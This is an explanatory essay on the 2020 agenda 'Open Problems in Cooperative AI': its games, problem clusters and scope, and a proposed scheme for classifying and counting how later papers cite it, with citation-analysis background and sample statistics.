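# How later papers have cited and used "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020)

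## The 2020 agenda and the problems it named

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how people and machines can find arrangements that leave all of them better off, and what AI systems can do to help. It draws on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), economics, political science, and decades of work on groups of interacting programs. The field got its name in 2020 from a workshop and from a long paper written for that workshop, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". Some researchers have since cited the paper to say that cooperation among AI systems matters, some to borrow its terms, and some because they work on a problem it lists. To recognise work of the third kind, readers need to know what the problems are and how sharply the 2020 paper defined them.

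### Authors, occasion and scope

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), referred to below as the 2020 agenda, has eight authors. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The other seven (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Larson was also at the University of Waterloo. The first draft dates from August 2019 and the finished one from 15 December 2020.

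The occasion for the agenda was the Cooperative AI workshop, held online on 12 December 2020 as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the workshop's programme, set aside half an hour for Graepel and Dafoe to present the agenda, and invited papers on ten topics, including commitment problems, negotiation, and trust and reputation. Four of the nine organisers also co-wrote the agenda. The organisers' announcement in September 2020 had already grouped the research under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, which are also the agenda's four headings, so a later paper that uses them could have taken them from either text.

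Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent can be a person, a program, a firm, a state, or anything else that makes choices. Cooperative AI is AI research that tries to help agents find these improvements. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given, which separates it from AI alignment, the effort to give a machine the same goals as its user. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between one person and the machine that serves them, while cooperative AI deals with "horizontal" problems, among several parties whose preferences all count.

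The border is less clear than that suggests. The agenda has a subsection on learning people's preferences, which is also a core topic of alignment. A few pages after defining the field by joint welfare, it gives a looser definition, "AI research which can help contribute to solving problems of cooperation", which seems to exclude little multi-agent research. The authors wanted a technically precise scope and warned that the term might otherwise acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that included aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's later *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening unit of a course, describes a field devoted to "improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". This wording focuses on the skill of the AI system rather than the joint welfare of the parties, which was the focus of the 2020 definition.

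### The small games behind the terms

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the players' interests agree. Under *pure common interest*, whatever raises one player's payoff also raises the others'. Drivers choosing which side of the road to use are close to this case. Under *pure conflicting interest*, one player's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. Games with *mixed motives* fall in the broad middle, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. Cooperation is possible in all of these games except those of pure conflict.

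Most of the agenda's argument is based on three two-player games. The table lists Row's payoff first, and "first action" means the action named first.

| Game | Both take the first action | Only Row does | Only Column does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (Stag or Hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (Swerve or Straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (Cooperate or Defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

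In the Stag Hunt, both players do best if both hunt the stag, and that is an equilibrium. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium too. With these payoffs Row should go for the stag only if the chance that Column does the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. A doubtful player will choose the hare, and both can end up with nothing although they know each other's payoffs perfectly well. Talk solves this. If Row announces "Stag" and Column believes it, Column's best reply is Stag, which in turn gives Row a reason to do as announced. (Strictly, the Stag Hunt falls short of pure common interest, since a hunter left alone with the stag would gladly swap places with the other.)

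Talking helps much less in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Row can announce that they will drive straight, but Column can pretend not to hear. Row needs a *commitment device*, something that makes a player do what they said they would. It can be soft, like a penalty for breaking one's word, or hard, like removing the other option. Once Row cannot swerve, Column gets 0.5 for swerving and 0 for driving straight, so Column swerves.

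The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (1.5 rather than 1 if the other cooperates, 0 rather than −0.5 if the other defects). Better information and more talk therefore won't help. Row can solve this with a *conditional* commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If Row committed to cooperate unconditionally, Column would defect and get 1.5.

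Someone still has to make that commitment binding, so the agenda considers *institutions*, the beliefs, norms or rules that determine how a group's members may act and what happens when they do. These include conventions such as driving on the left, norms backed by informal punishment, and formal bodies such as courts. An institution can change a game's payoffs or link it to other games. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats without end and players value each round at δ times the one before. Lasting cooperation is then worth 1/(1−δ), while a single betrayal followed by mutual defection is worth 1.5, so cooperation can last if δ is at least one third.

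### How much attention each kind of game received

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued that AI researchers had put too much of their effort into situations of pure conflict. There are 144 distinct two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some common interest. Yet the celebrated successes of multi-agent learning came in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict.

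Dafoe and colleagues checked that impression with a citation analysis. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to label multi-agent papers as studies of common interest, mixed motives or conflict, then compared how often different fields cited each kind. Papers in machine learning and in reinforcement learning (training by reward) gave about 10 to 15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

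They rightly call the labelling a rough proxy. They give three sample keywords and no counts of papers, and a word like "chess" will also catch papers that use the game only to test a search method. The gap is wide enough that some difference would probably remain with better labelling. Even at the top of the range, about 85% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning went to something other than pure conflict, so the finding is only that machine learning leans more toward pure conflict than other fields do. They also offer an innocent explanation, which is that researchers may have chosen such problems because the mathematics is easier. In two-player games where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and standard methods compute it efficiently.

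### The problems, cluster by cluster

Most of the agenda's problems are in its fourth section, which groups them into four clusters. The problems listed below are specific enough that a reader can reasonably judge whether a later paper worked on them.

| Cluster | Problem | Section of the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Infer another agent's private information from its actions | 4.1.1 |
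| Understanding | Predict another agent's strategy well enough to sustain cooperation, or to start it | 4.1.2 |
| Understanding | Learn preferences, including those of agents with a reason to misstate them | 4.1.3 |
| Understanding | Handle recursive beliefs: what A thinks B thinks A thinks | 4.1.4 |
| Communication | Build common ground between people and machines | 4.2.1 |
| Communication | Bring the signalling systems that machines invent closer to human language | 4.2.2 |
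| Communication | Train agents to teach and to learn from teachers | 4.2.3 |
| Communication | Keep communication honest when interests conflict | 4.2.4 |
| Communication | Build agents and protocols for negotiation | 4.2.4 |
| Commitment | Develop languages for specifying commitments, including conditional ones | 4.3.1 |
| Commitment | Compute the best action to commit to, and predict how others will respond | 4.3.1 |
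| Commitment | Find domains, such as disarmament, where a new commitment would raise welfare | 4.3.1 |
| Commitment | Build devices from reputation, delegation, contracts or hardware | 4.3.2 |
| Institutions | Predict which norms will work well | 4.4.1 |
| Institutions | Train agents to carry norms over to new situations and partners | 4.4.1 |
| Institutions | Ask whether the axioms of voting theory suit groups of people and machines | 4.4.2 |
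| Institutions | Let AI design mechanisms, including ones other than auctions | 4.4.2, 4.4.4 |
| Institutions | Compare the merits of different reputation systems | 4.4.3 |

It can be hard to say what progress on an entry would look like, and recursive beliefs are an example. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. If each agent knows the length of the game, knows that the other knows it, and so on through ten levels, both defect from the start. With fewer levels, the reasoning stops before it reaches the first round, and the agents can still cooperate. An agent that improves at recursive reasoning may therefore cooperate less, as the authors point out.

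The central difficulty in the communication cluster is the incentive to deceive. Dafoe and colleagues describe two established remedies, costly signals and mechanism design. A costly signal is a message too difficult for a liar to send, such as a good grade in an arduous course. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which telling the truth is each participant's best move. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that machine learning could find such rules in settings too complex for exact solutions. Teaching poses a separate difficulty because nobody can judge a teacher until the student has learned, so an artificial teacher would have to wait for the feedback it learns from.

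The entries on commitment are the most technical. A contract language needs a grammar for stating who must do what under which conditions, and a semantics that fixes which actions count as compliance. The underlying idea is much older than the agenda. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a paper on agents that cooperate with others like themselves, traces one version through McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). In that version, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a computer program that can read the opponent's program. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither has a reason to switch because the other's program would then defect. The agenda introduces this idea, called "program equilibrium", in its subsection on understanding,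 and cites Tennenholtz again under commitment by delegation. It also discusses reputation under both commitment and institutions. A later paper can therefore belong to two clusters even if its own subject is clear.

On institutions, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" quotes the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that "changing the game" is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. Its most distinctive proposal for changing the game is that people state what they want from an institution and an AI system searches for rules that deliver it. The authors expected such rules to perform better but to be less simple and transparent, and they asked whether voters value a plain voting rule partly because they can see how it works.

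The agenda's fifth section, on downsides, raises further questions outside the four clusters. Understanding an opponent reveals their weaknesses, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are beneficial on balance, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They leave open which capabilities favour cooperation over coercion, though contracts that need every party's consent are one candidate.

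### Directions, and a bet

Most of these entries are directions for research. They typically use verbs such as "explore", "develop" and "better understand", and few state what result would settle the question. For instance, "Which norms will have the best properties" doesn't specify the properties. Some entries are exceptions, since the best action to commit to is well defined once the game is specified, and a mechanism either makes truth-telling each participant's best move or it doesn't. For the rest, a later author can truthfully claim to have worked on a problem, but no one can check how much progress the work made.

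"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" called for training environments in which cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", but proposed no measure. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, including Leibo, proposed one in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). They score an agent by the proportion of players in a scenario who end up following jointly cooperative strategies. They vary both the rules and the mix of players. In some scenarios copies of the agent form the majority and face a few outsiders, while in others the agent is the outsider and has to fit in. In their 2024 contest, developers had to submit agents without seeing the final scenarios. Some agents did moderately well in negotiation, but they struggled where success depended on persuasion or on enforcing norms. The score is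 limited because the designers must decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative, but most of the 2020 entries lack a criterion of this kind.

The problems were not new. Every cluster rests on a large literature that the agenda cites at length, including work on theory of mind from 1985, learning preferences from behaviour from 2000, signalling theory from 1973, and Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on the limits of voting rules. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus had already called for the study of mixed motives in 1997, and had sorted multi-agent work along dimensions that the agenda takes up again. Someone who studies negotiation or auctions in 2023 could therefore have come to the topic through any of several older literatures, and readers cannot tell which from a citation of the 2020 agenda.

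Dafoe and colleagues wrote that a research field expresses "a bet about where productive conversations lie". They bet that scattered lines of work would gain from a common goal, a shared vocabulary and regular contact with the other sciences of cooperation. By that standard, even a paper that only adopts the agenda's terms has some value, provided that the terms help people in different fields use one another's results. Dafoe and colleagues named no outcome that would show the conversations to have been unproductive, so the bet is hard to prove wrong. They also mention two other statements from about the same time with overlapping aims.

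In May 2021 *Nature* published a shorter version of the case, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel wrote it with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, who had helped to organise the workshop. The six argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research and so needs its own science, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021). By then the field also had a foundation with $15 million. GovAI, Dafoe's own centre, says on its page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the foundation resulted from the 2020 paper.

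Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the comment for the Alignment Newsletter, divided its subject into cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and between people using tools such as machine translation. Shah liked the comment's aims but was less sure of its approach. It favoured training many agents together by reinforcement learning, and Shah thought that using human judgments to tune a large language model towards cooperation might work better.

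## What a citation can do: motivate, lend a framework, or point to a problem

A reference list shows which works a paper cites but not why. To learn why, a reader has to look at the *citation context*, the sentence or passage containing the reference, and judge the reference's *citation function*, or its role in the citing text. A reference may give background, for example, or supply a method. In *A Meta-analysis of Semantic Classification of Citations*, a review of 60 papers, Kunnath, Herrmannova and colleagues trace the study of these functions to Eugene Garfield. In 1965 he listed 15 reasons for citing, including paying homage to pioneers and identifying a method, but he did not investigate how often each occurs.

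### How researchers have sorted citations

Ten years later, Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975), in *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations*, took 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics from the journal *Physical Review* and classified their 575 references. Their scheme had four pairs of opposites:

- conceptual or operational: the authors took an idea from the cited work, or a tool
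- organic or perfunctory: the paper depends on the cited work, or its authors merely acknowledge it
- evolutionary or juxtapositional: the paper builds on the cited work, or offers an alternative
- confirmative or negational: the authors treat the cited work as right, or as wrong

Moravcsik and Murugesan judged 41% of the references perfunctory. Nearly a third were redundant, meaning that several references made the same point.

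Those figures depend a good deal on the categories. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra replied in the same year with six classes, assigning each reference to only one. In 43 articles, also from high-energy physics, they found only 20% of references perfunctory. But they had another class for inessential references, called "additional", which may have included some that Moravcsik and Murugesan would have called perfunctory. In *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (1978), Murugesan and Moravcsik reported that reproducibility tests supported their own scheme, and described differences between specialties and between world regions.

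*A decade of in-text citation analysis based on natural language processing* (Iqbal, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1983 study by Prabha in which authors considered only about a third of their references important.

*Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015) uses a stricter standard. It counts a citation as important only if the citing paper uses or extends the cited work, and as incidental if the citing paper mentions it as related work or compares results with it. An expert labelled 465 pairs of citing and cited papers from computational linguistics and judged only 14.6% of the citations important. On a subset of the pairs, two experts agreed on whether a citation was important in 93.9% of cases, and on which of these four types it was in 83.6%.

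This scheme mixes how much a paper depends on a reference with what the reference is for. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) recorded the two separately. It called a citation *essential* if a reader needs it to understand what the citing paper contributes, and *positioning* if it places the paper in a wider context. Two trained annotators labelled each of 1,969 citations in computational linguistics for both this distinction and function. *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) dropped the distinction and settled on six functions, which later researchers have often adopted or adapted. The last column of the table shows how often the 2016 annotators judged each kind of citation essential.

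| Label | Meaning | Judged essential |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The cited work gives relevant information about the field | 0% |
| Motivation | It shows a need for certain data, goals or methods | 7% |
| Uses | The authors use its data, methods or the like | 98% |
| Extends | The authors develop its data or methods further | 95% |
| Compares or contrasts | The authors point out similarities or differences | 23% |
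| Future work | The authors may take it up later | 0% |

Just over half of the citations were background. Only 98 were motivation and 22 were extensions, even though the researchers had used keywords to find more of the rare kinds. The percentages for those labels are therefore rough. The 2016 version also had a seventh label, "continuation", for authors who build on their own earlier work.

A citation often needs more than one label. For *MULTICITE*, Lauscher, Ko and colleagues (2022) had graduate students label 12,653 citation contexts, and 19.3% of the citations received more than one label. In 17.1% of cases, the context was longer than one sentence. The researchers chose papers that mention the same reference many times, so both figures are probably lower in ordinary papers. Motivation in particular was seldom clear from a single sentence. In one example, the first sentence describes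 an earlier method for sorting texts by topic, and the reader learns only from the next that the citing authors set out to improve it.

### Why these labels fit an agenda badly

Researchers developed most of the recent schemes on papers in computational linguistics, where the cited work typically offers something others can run or measure, such as a program that tags parts of speech. The 2020 agenda offers very little of that kind. It presents no algorithm or dataset, and its main empirical result is the small citation analysis of games of conflict. Later authors can instead use its definition, its division into four clusters, its list of problems, or its argument that cooperation deserves more research.

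The label "motivation" is the most ambiguous. Suppose one author cites the agenda when writing that cooperation between machines will matter to society, and another cites it when writing that the field lacks a language for conditional commitments, then builds one. Both citations count as motivation because both authors use the agenda to show a need for certain goals or methods, but only the second author takes up one of its problems. The example from Lauscher and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way, since they label it "motivation" although the citing authors go on to work on the method they cite.

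Some older schemes came closer to making the distinction. In 1977 Ina Spiegel-Rösing sorted 2,309 citations from the journal *Science Studies* into 13 categories, one of which was for works that were "the specific point of departure" for the research question. In 2006 Simone Teufel and colleagues had one class for works that the citing authors used as a starting point (1.5% of 2,829 citations) and another for favourable mentions of an approach or the problem it addressed (2.2%). When Jurgens and colleagues added Teufel's data to their own, they filed the starting points under "extends" and the favourable mentions under "motivation". That was reasonable for training a program, which needs plenty of examples of each label, but for the agenda it would split the citations of interest between two labels and mix them with others.

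Sorting citations by importance would also give odd results. Valenzuela and colleagues treat following another paper's definition as a use of that paper, so a citation would count as important if the citing paper borrowed a single definition from the agenda. If a paper was entirely about a problem on the agenda's list but mentioned the agenda only in a survey of related work, that citation would probably count as incidental.

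### Five labels and their tests

The labels in the next table distinguish the kinds of citation that matter for a research agenda. Each label has a test that a second reader can apply without guessing what the citing authors were thinking.

| Label | What the citing authors do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | List the agenda as one example of work in the area | Could they delete the reference and leave every sentence as it is, and do all the other tests fail? |
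| Motivational citation | Cite it for the general claim that cooperation among AI systems matters | Does the passage make that claim, and could another work arguing for cooperation replace the agenda with no other change? |
| Framework citation | Take over its definitions or its four-part division | Without the agenda, would they have to define a term afresh or rearrange part of the paper? |
| Problem citation | Work on a problem the agenda names, and write that they do | Can the reader point to the problem in the agenda, to the passage that takes it up, and to the part of the paper that works on it? |
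| Attributed result | Credit the agenda with a finding | Does the passage still mean the same if it begins "Dafoe and colleagues found that"? |

Asking what the authors would have to rewrite if they removed the agenda works well for framework citations. If a paper's sections follow the agenda's four clusters, the arrangement would be unexplained without it. The workshop organisers had published the same four headings, so the paper has to refer to the agenda where it introduces them. The question works poorly for problem citations. A paper on negotiation could drop its reference to the agenda and keep every experiment, because research on negotiation is decades older. The test for a problem citation is therefore whether three passages match. This lenient test can show that the authors connected their work with the agenda, but not that they would have done something else without it.

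When a paper attributes a result to the agenda, we also check whether the agenda reports it. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" does report a comparison of how different fields cite work on pure conflict. It also covers program equilibrium, but cites it as older work by other researchers, so crediting Dafoe and colleagues with it is a mistake. We label both citations as attributed results and note the mistake in the second.

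A few rules settle most of the remaining cases:

- A passage receives every label whose test it passes.
- The reader judges the whole passage about the agenda, including neighbouring sentences, and labels separate mentions separately.
- Authors who name a problem only to leave it for future work have not worked on it, so theirs is not a problem citation.

The scheme has no label for disagreement. Jurgens and colleagues also left praise and blame out of their own scheme, because earlier studies had found open criticism rare and hard to classify. If an author disputes the agenda's definition of the field, a sentence describing the objection is more useful than a label.

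Nobody has yet measured how often two readers would agree on these five labels. Kunnath and colleagues note that agreement tends to fall substantially when a scheme makes finer distinctions. Readers will probably disagree most about whether a citation is a passing mention or motivational, since writers often combine a list of references with a vague remark that the subject is important. These disagreements matter less here, because neither label implies that the citing authors took up a problem.

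### Six constructed examples

The passages in this table are invented. AGENDA stands for a reference to the 2020 agenda, and X and Y stand for references to other works.

| | Constructed passage | What the paper does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Learning in groups of agents has become an active field (X; Y; AGENDA)." | Speeds up the training of warehouse robots | Passing mention |
| 2 | "Cooperation is a central challenge for AI (AGENDA)." | Trains agents to negotiate, and never mentions the agenda again | Motivational |
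| 3 | "Following AGENDA, we speak of a problem of cooperation when agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so." | Surveys research on self-driving cars | Framework |
| 4 | "Agents lack a good language for conditional commitments (AGENDA). We design one and test it in three games." | Designs and tests the language | Problem |
| 5 | "We adopt the four clusters of AGENDA and contribute to the third, commitment, with agents that sign binding contracts." | Builds the agents | Framework and problem |
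| 6 | "Machine learning researchers cite work on pure conflict more often than economists do (AGENDA)." | Argues for new test environments | Attributed result |

Passage 1 is a grouped citation, in which several references share one set of brackets. Without the agenda, X and Y would still support the sentence. But grouping alone doesn't determine the label. If the same three references followed the claim that machines must learn to cooperate, the citation would be motivational, and also redundant in Moravcsik and Murugesan's sense. The reader should note the grouping in either case, because it shows that the passage does not rely on the agenda alone. In a longer sentence, the reader should also check which part the agenda is cited for. Iqbal and colleagues list this among the difficulties of labelling by hand, since one half of a sentence may refer to a work while the other half has nothing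 to do with it.

Without its second sentence, Passage 4 would pass for background. Jurgens and colleagues found a real case of this in a paper that described ImageNet, a large database of labelled pictures. The sentence with the citation only explained what ImageNet is, but the sentence before it showed that the paper's own data was built on ImageNet. A reader who copies out single sentences will therefore miss some citations that point to a problem.

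Passage 5 fits two labels equally well. It is a framework citation because the paper takes its four clusters from the agenda. It also points to a problem, because the paper's agents sign contracts, which the agenda lists as a possible commitment device.

Passage 6 meets the criteria for an attributed result, and the agenda does contain the finding. However, the passage omits the original's qualifications, so the label needs a note saying so.

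### Recording the paper and the passage separately

Passage 2 is the hardest to classify because the paper trains agents to negotiate, a problem on the agenda's list, but cites the agenda only for the general claim in its first line. A reader who saw only that line would group it with papers that address none of the agenda's problems, while the experiments alone might lead a reader to count it as a response to the agenda, although the paper never says it is one.

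A reader can avoid both errors by recording which of the agenda's problems each citing paper works on, if any, and the label for each passage that cites the agenda. For the negotiation paper, the records are "negotiation" and "motivational citation". The paper is evidence that people work on a problem the agenda lists, but not that they took the problem from the agenda.

A paper can also claim to work on one of the agenda's problems without doing so. For example, a paper might say it takes up the problem of keeping communication honest when interests conflict, but train agents that all receive the same reward. Those agents have no reason to lie to one another, so the experiments don't address the problem, and the citation fails the test for a problem citation. Readers who saw only the citing passage would have to trust the paper's description of its own work.

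It also helps to note whether any of the agenda's eight authors co-wrote the citing paper. Jurgens and colleagues judged 90% of continuations essential, which is about what one would expect when people continue their own project. A problem citation by Dafoe or Leibo may be genuine, but it is weaker evidence that the agenda reached anyone new.

A record of what a paper does with a citation is also more reliable than a record of why the author included it, because a reader can check the use against the paper's methods and results. Reasons for citing are much harder to establish, and the linguist John Swales wrote in 1986 that they "must remain a matter for conjecture" (quoted by Kunnath and colleagues). More recent evidence comes from *FINECITE*, in which Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark which words around a citation describe the information cited, which describe how the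 citing authors use or judge it, and which explain why they included it. Annotators agreed more about which words were relevant than about what those words were for. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.75 for the passage as a whole, 0.65 for the information cited, 0.42 for its use and 0.34 for the reason.

The tests for the five labels therefore rely on what authors wrote and did, not their motives, so they can miss influence that authors don't acknowledge. According to Kunnath and colleagues, authors are sometimes reluctant to acknowledge using a particular method from earlier research, and the same may be true of a problem they found in someone else's agenda. The whole project in the imaginary negotiation paper could have come from the 2020 agenda, even though the paper cites it only in the first line.

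## How to count the uses, and how far to trust the count

Nobody appears to have published a study of how later papers use the 2020 agenda. The study would be fairly small, since two people could read a good sample of the citing papers in full. The main difficulty would be deciding which papers to sample and how much to conclude from them.

### Collecting the citing papers

A count starts with a citation index, a database of which works cite which. OpenAlex, a free index of hundreds of millions of works, has a "cites" filter that finds the works citing a given one. The page for "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" on the preprint server arXiv links to three other indexes: NASA ADS, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. A study should use at least two indexes, because each can miss papers that another includes.

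Citation totals can differ severalfold, even on a single page. Rankless' *Allan Dafoe*, a 2026 profile based on OpenAlex data, lists 9,700 total citations for Dafoe but only 2,300 "indexed" ones. An indexed citation must come from a paper in the database that has itself been cited. This excludes citations from many of the newest papers, which are numerous in a young field. The profile displays 20 of Dafoe's works, but not the agenda or the 2021 *Nature* comment. Rankless' *Kevin R. McKee*, as it stood in December 2025, lists 81 indexed citations across 14 papers for McKee, who also co-wrote the agenda. Either the agenda has at most 81 indexed citations or the database doesn't list it among McKee's papers.

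According to Rankless, OpenAlex has incomplete records, confuses authors with similar names, and updates late. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks scholarly, including theses and reports, so its totals are usually higher. Semantic Scholar covers mainly publications in English and also updates late. A citation total for the paper means little without the name of the index and the date of the search.

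Software bugs can also distort a collection of citations. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, studied how scientists use large pretrained AI models. When they first requested references from Semantic Scholar, 62% of the open-access papers seemed to have none, because a bug sometimes dropped results from requests for 200 or more papers. Anyone collecting citations of the agenda should check a few papers by hand before concluding that a reference is missing.

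The next step is to merge duplicate entries. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the agenda by Dafoe and colleagues under CoRR, arXiv's computer science section. GovAI's website lists it as a "DeepMind Report" and also has an extended abstract. Citations of any of these count toward the same total. The only arXiv version is from 15 December 2020, but Chacon-Chamorro (2025), in *Recommended Readings on Cooperative AI (Vol. 1)*, dates the agenda 2021. A search for the title and the year 2020 would miss a reference like that, so it is safer to match on the title and first author.

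Citing papers also have duplicates, since many appear first as a preprint and then in a conference or journal. Each paper should count once. The readers can label its latest version but should date it by the first version that cites the agenda, because publication may come a year or two later.

The *Nature* comment by Dafoe, Graepel and colleagues is a separate, four-page text with its own permanent identifier. A paper that cites only the comment should not count as citing the agenda, since its authors may never have seen the agenda's list of problems. But leaving out the comment entirely would understate how widely the case for the field spread. It is best to keep a separate list for each text and record which papers are on both. Readers should also check the reference itself, because an author can easily pair one work's title with the other's year.

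### Reading and labelling

An index records that a paper cites the agenda, but the readers need every passage that does so. They should search the full text for the reference number, for "Dafoe", and for phrases such as "cooperative AI" and "problem of cooperation". Trišović and colleagues relied on the sentences around each citation, and they note that this misses authors who cite a model once in general terms and later use it without citing it again. Similarly, a paper may cite the agenda in its introduction and use its definition ten pages later without citing it again.

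Some papers will be behind a paywall. Trišović and colleagues give extra weight to each paper they can read, to represent those they can't. If an index lists 50 citing papers from 2023 and the readers can open 40, each of the 40 counts as 1.25 papers. This weighting is fair only if the closed papers cite the agenda in the same way as the open ones. The weighted figures become unreliable when a few papers have to represent many, and Trišović and colleagues left out fields in which each paper would have had to represent 15 or more.

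Two people should then label the passages separately, using the tests for passing mentions, motivational citations and the other categories, and report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. A simple percentage of agreement can mislead. In the following hypothetical example, two readers decide whether each of 120 papers contains a problem citation.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
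|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 12 | 6 |
| First reader: no | 6 | 96 |

The two readers agree on 108 papers, or 90%. But each said "no" to 85% of the papers, so much of this agreement could be chance. Two readers who assigned "yes" and "no" at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of the papers. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the readers achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The readers agree well about which papers lack a problem citation, but of the 18 papers where each reader found one, the other reader found one in only 12.

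That is close to what trained annotators achieve in practice. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco, 2026), five annotators sorted 998 citations from papers that combine language technology with social science into seven purposes. For 646 of the citations, everyone who labelled the citation chose the same purpose. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.596.

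The researchers got a much higher alpha, 0.84, when two experts read whole articles and rated on a five-point scale how deeply each article engaged with a cited work. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second counts near misses as partial agreement and most disagreements were by a single point. Still, it may be easier to agree on how much a paper relies on the agenda than on the purpose of a single sentence. A study could ask its readers for both judgments with little extra work.

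Finally, the readers should separately report papers by any of the agenda's eight authors. The arXiv record lists their names. Comparing these with the author list printed on each paper is better than relying on an index's author profiles, which can combine two people into one profile or divide one person's papers among several.

### The nearest model

The closest published study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), covers a whole branch of research. It examines whether interpretability and analysis research, which tries to explain how language-processing systems work and behave, has affected the rest of its field. Critics had complained that this research produced few insights anyone could act on. The study used a citation graph, a survey and manual annotation.

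The graph contains every paper from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus all the works that those papers cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384 papers. A program trained to assign papers to research areas correctly told interpretability papers from others 78% and 88% of the time on two test sets. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the area.

The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those, 60% said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own research, compared with 91% of the respondents who worked on it. Only nine respondents said it did not affect their work. Most agreed that progress would have been slower without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. The respondents who knew the research best tended to rate its effect lower.

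Two of the researchers then coded the themes of 556 papers from titles and abstracts, agreeing more than 90% of the time, and did the same for 29 papers that respondents had named as influences. Semantic Scholar automatically marks some citations as "highly influential". Among papers outside interpretability that had such a citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over 33% proposed new methods. The field's most prominent work seemed to depend less on interpretability research, since 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from other areas had no highly influential citation to any interpretability paper.

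Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider citation context. Apart from using Semantic Scholar's automatic labels, they can't distinguish a paper that builds on an interpretability finding from one that lists it as background. That limitation is reasonable in a study of 185,384 papers, but in a study of a single agenda it is practical to read the citing passages.

The survey is the part most worth copying. Researchers could ask people who cite the agenda whether they had read it before choosing their problem, which a paper's text seldom reveals. Mosbach and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so people who valued the research may have been more likely to answer. Everyone who cites the agenda can be listed, so researchers could invite all of them and report how many replied, although they would still miss anyone who used the agenda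 without citing it.

### What a sample of 120 papers can show

Suppose that two readers label a random sample of 120 citing papers and, after settling their differences, find 18 with a problem citation. These numbers are hypothetical. The share is 15%, but another sample would have given a slightly different one. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's formula, which suits small shares, gives the interval as

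(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of papers, and z is 1.96. For 18 papers in 120, the interval is about 10% to 22%. That is enough to conclude that problem citations are a minority, and also that they are more than a rarity.

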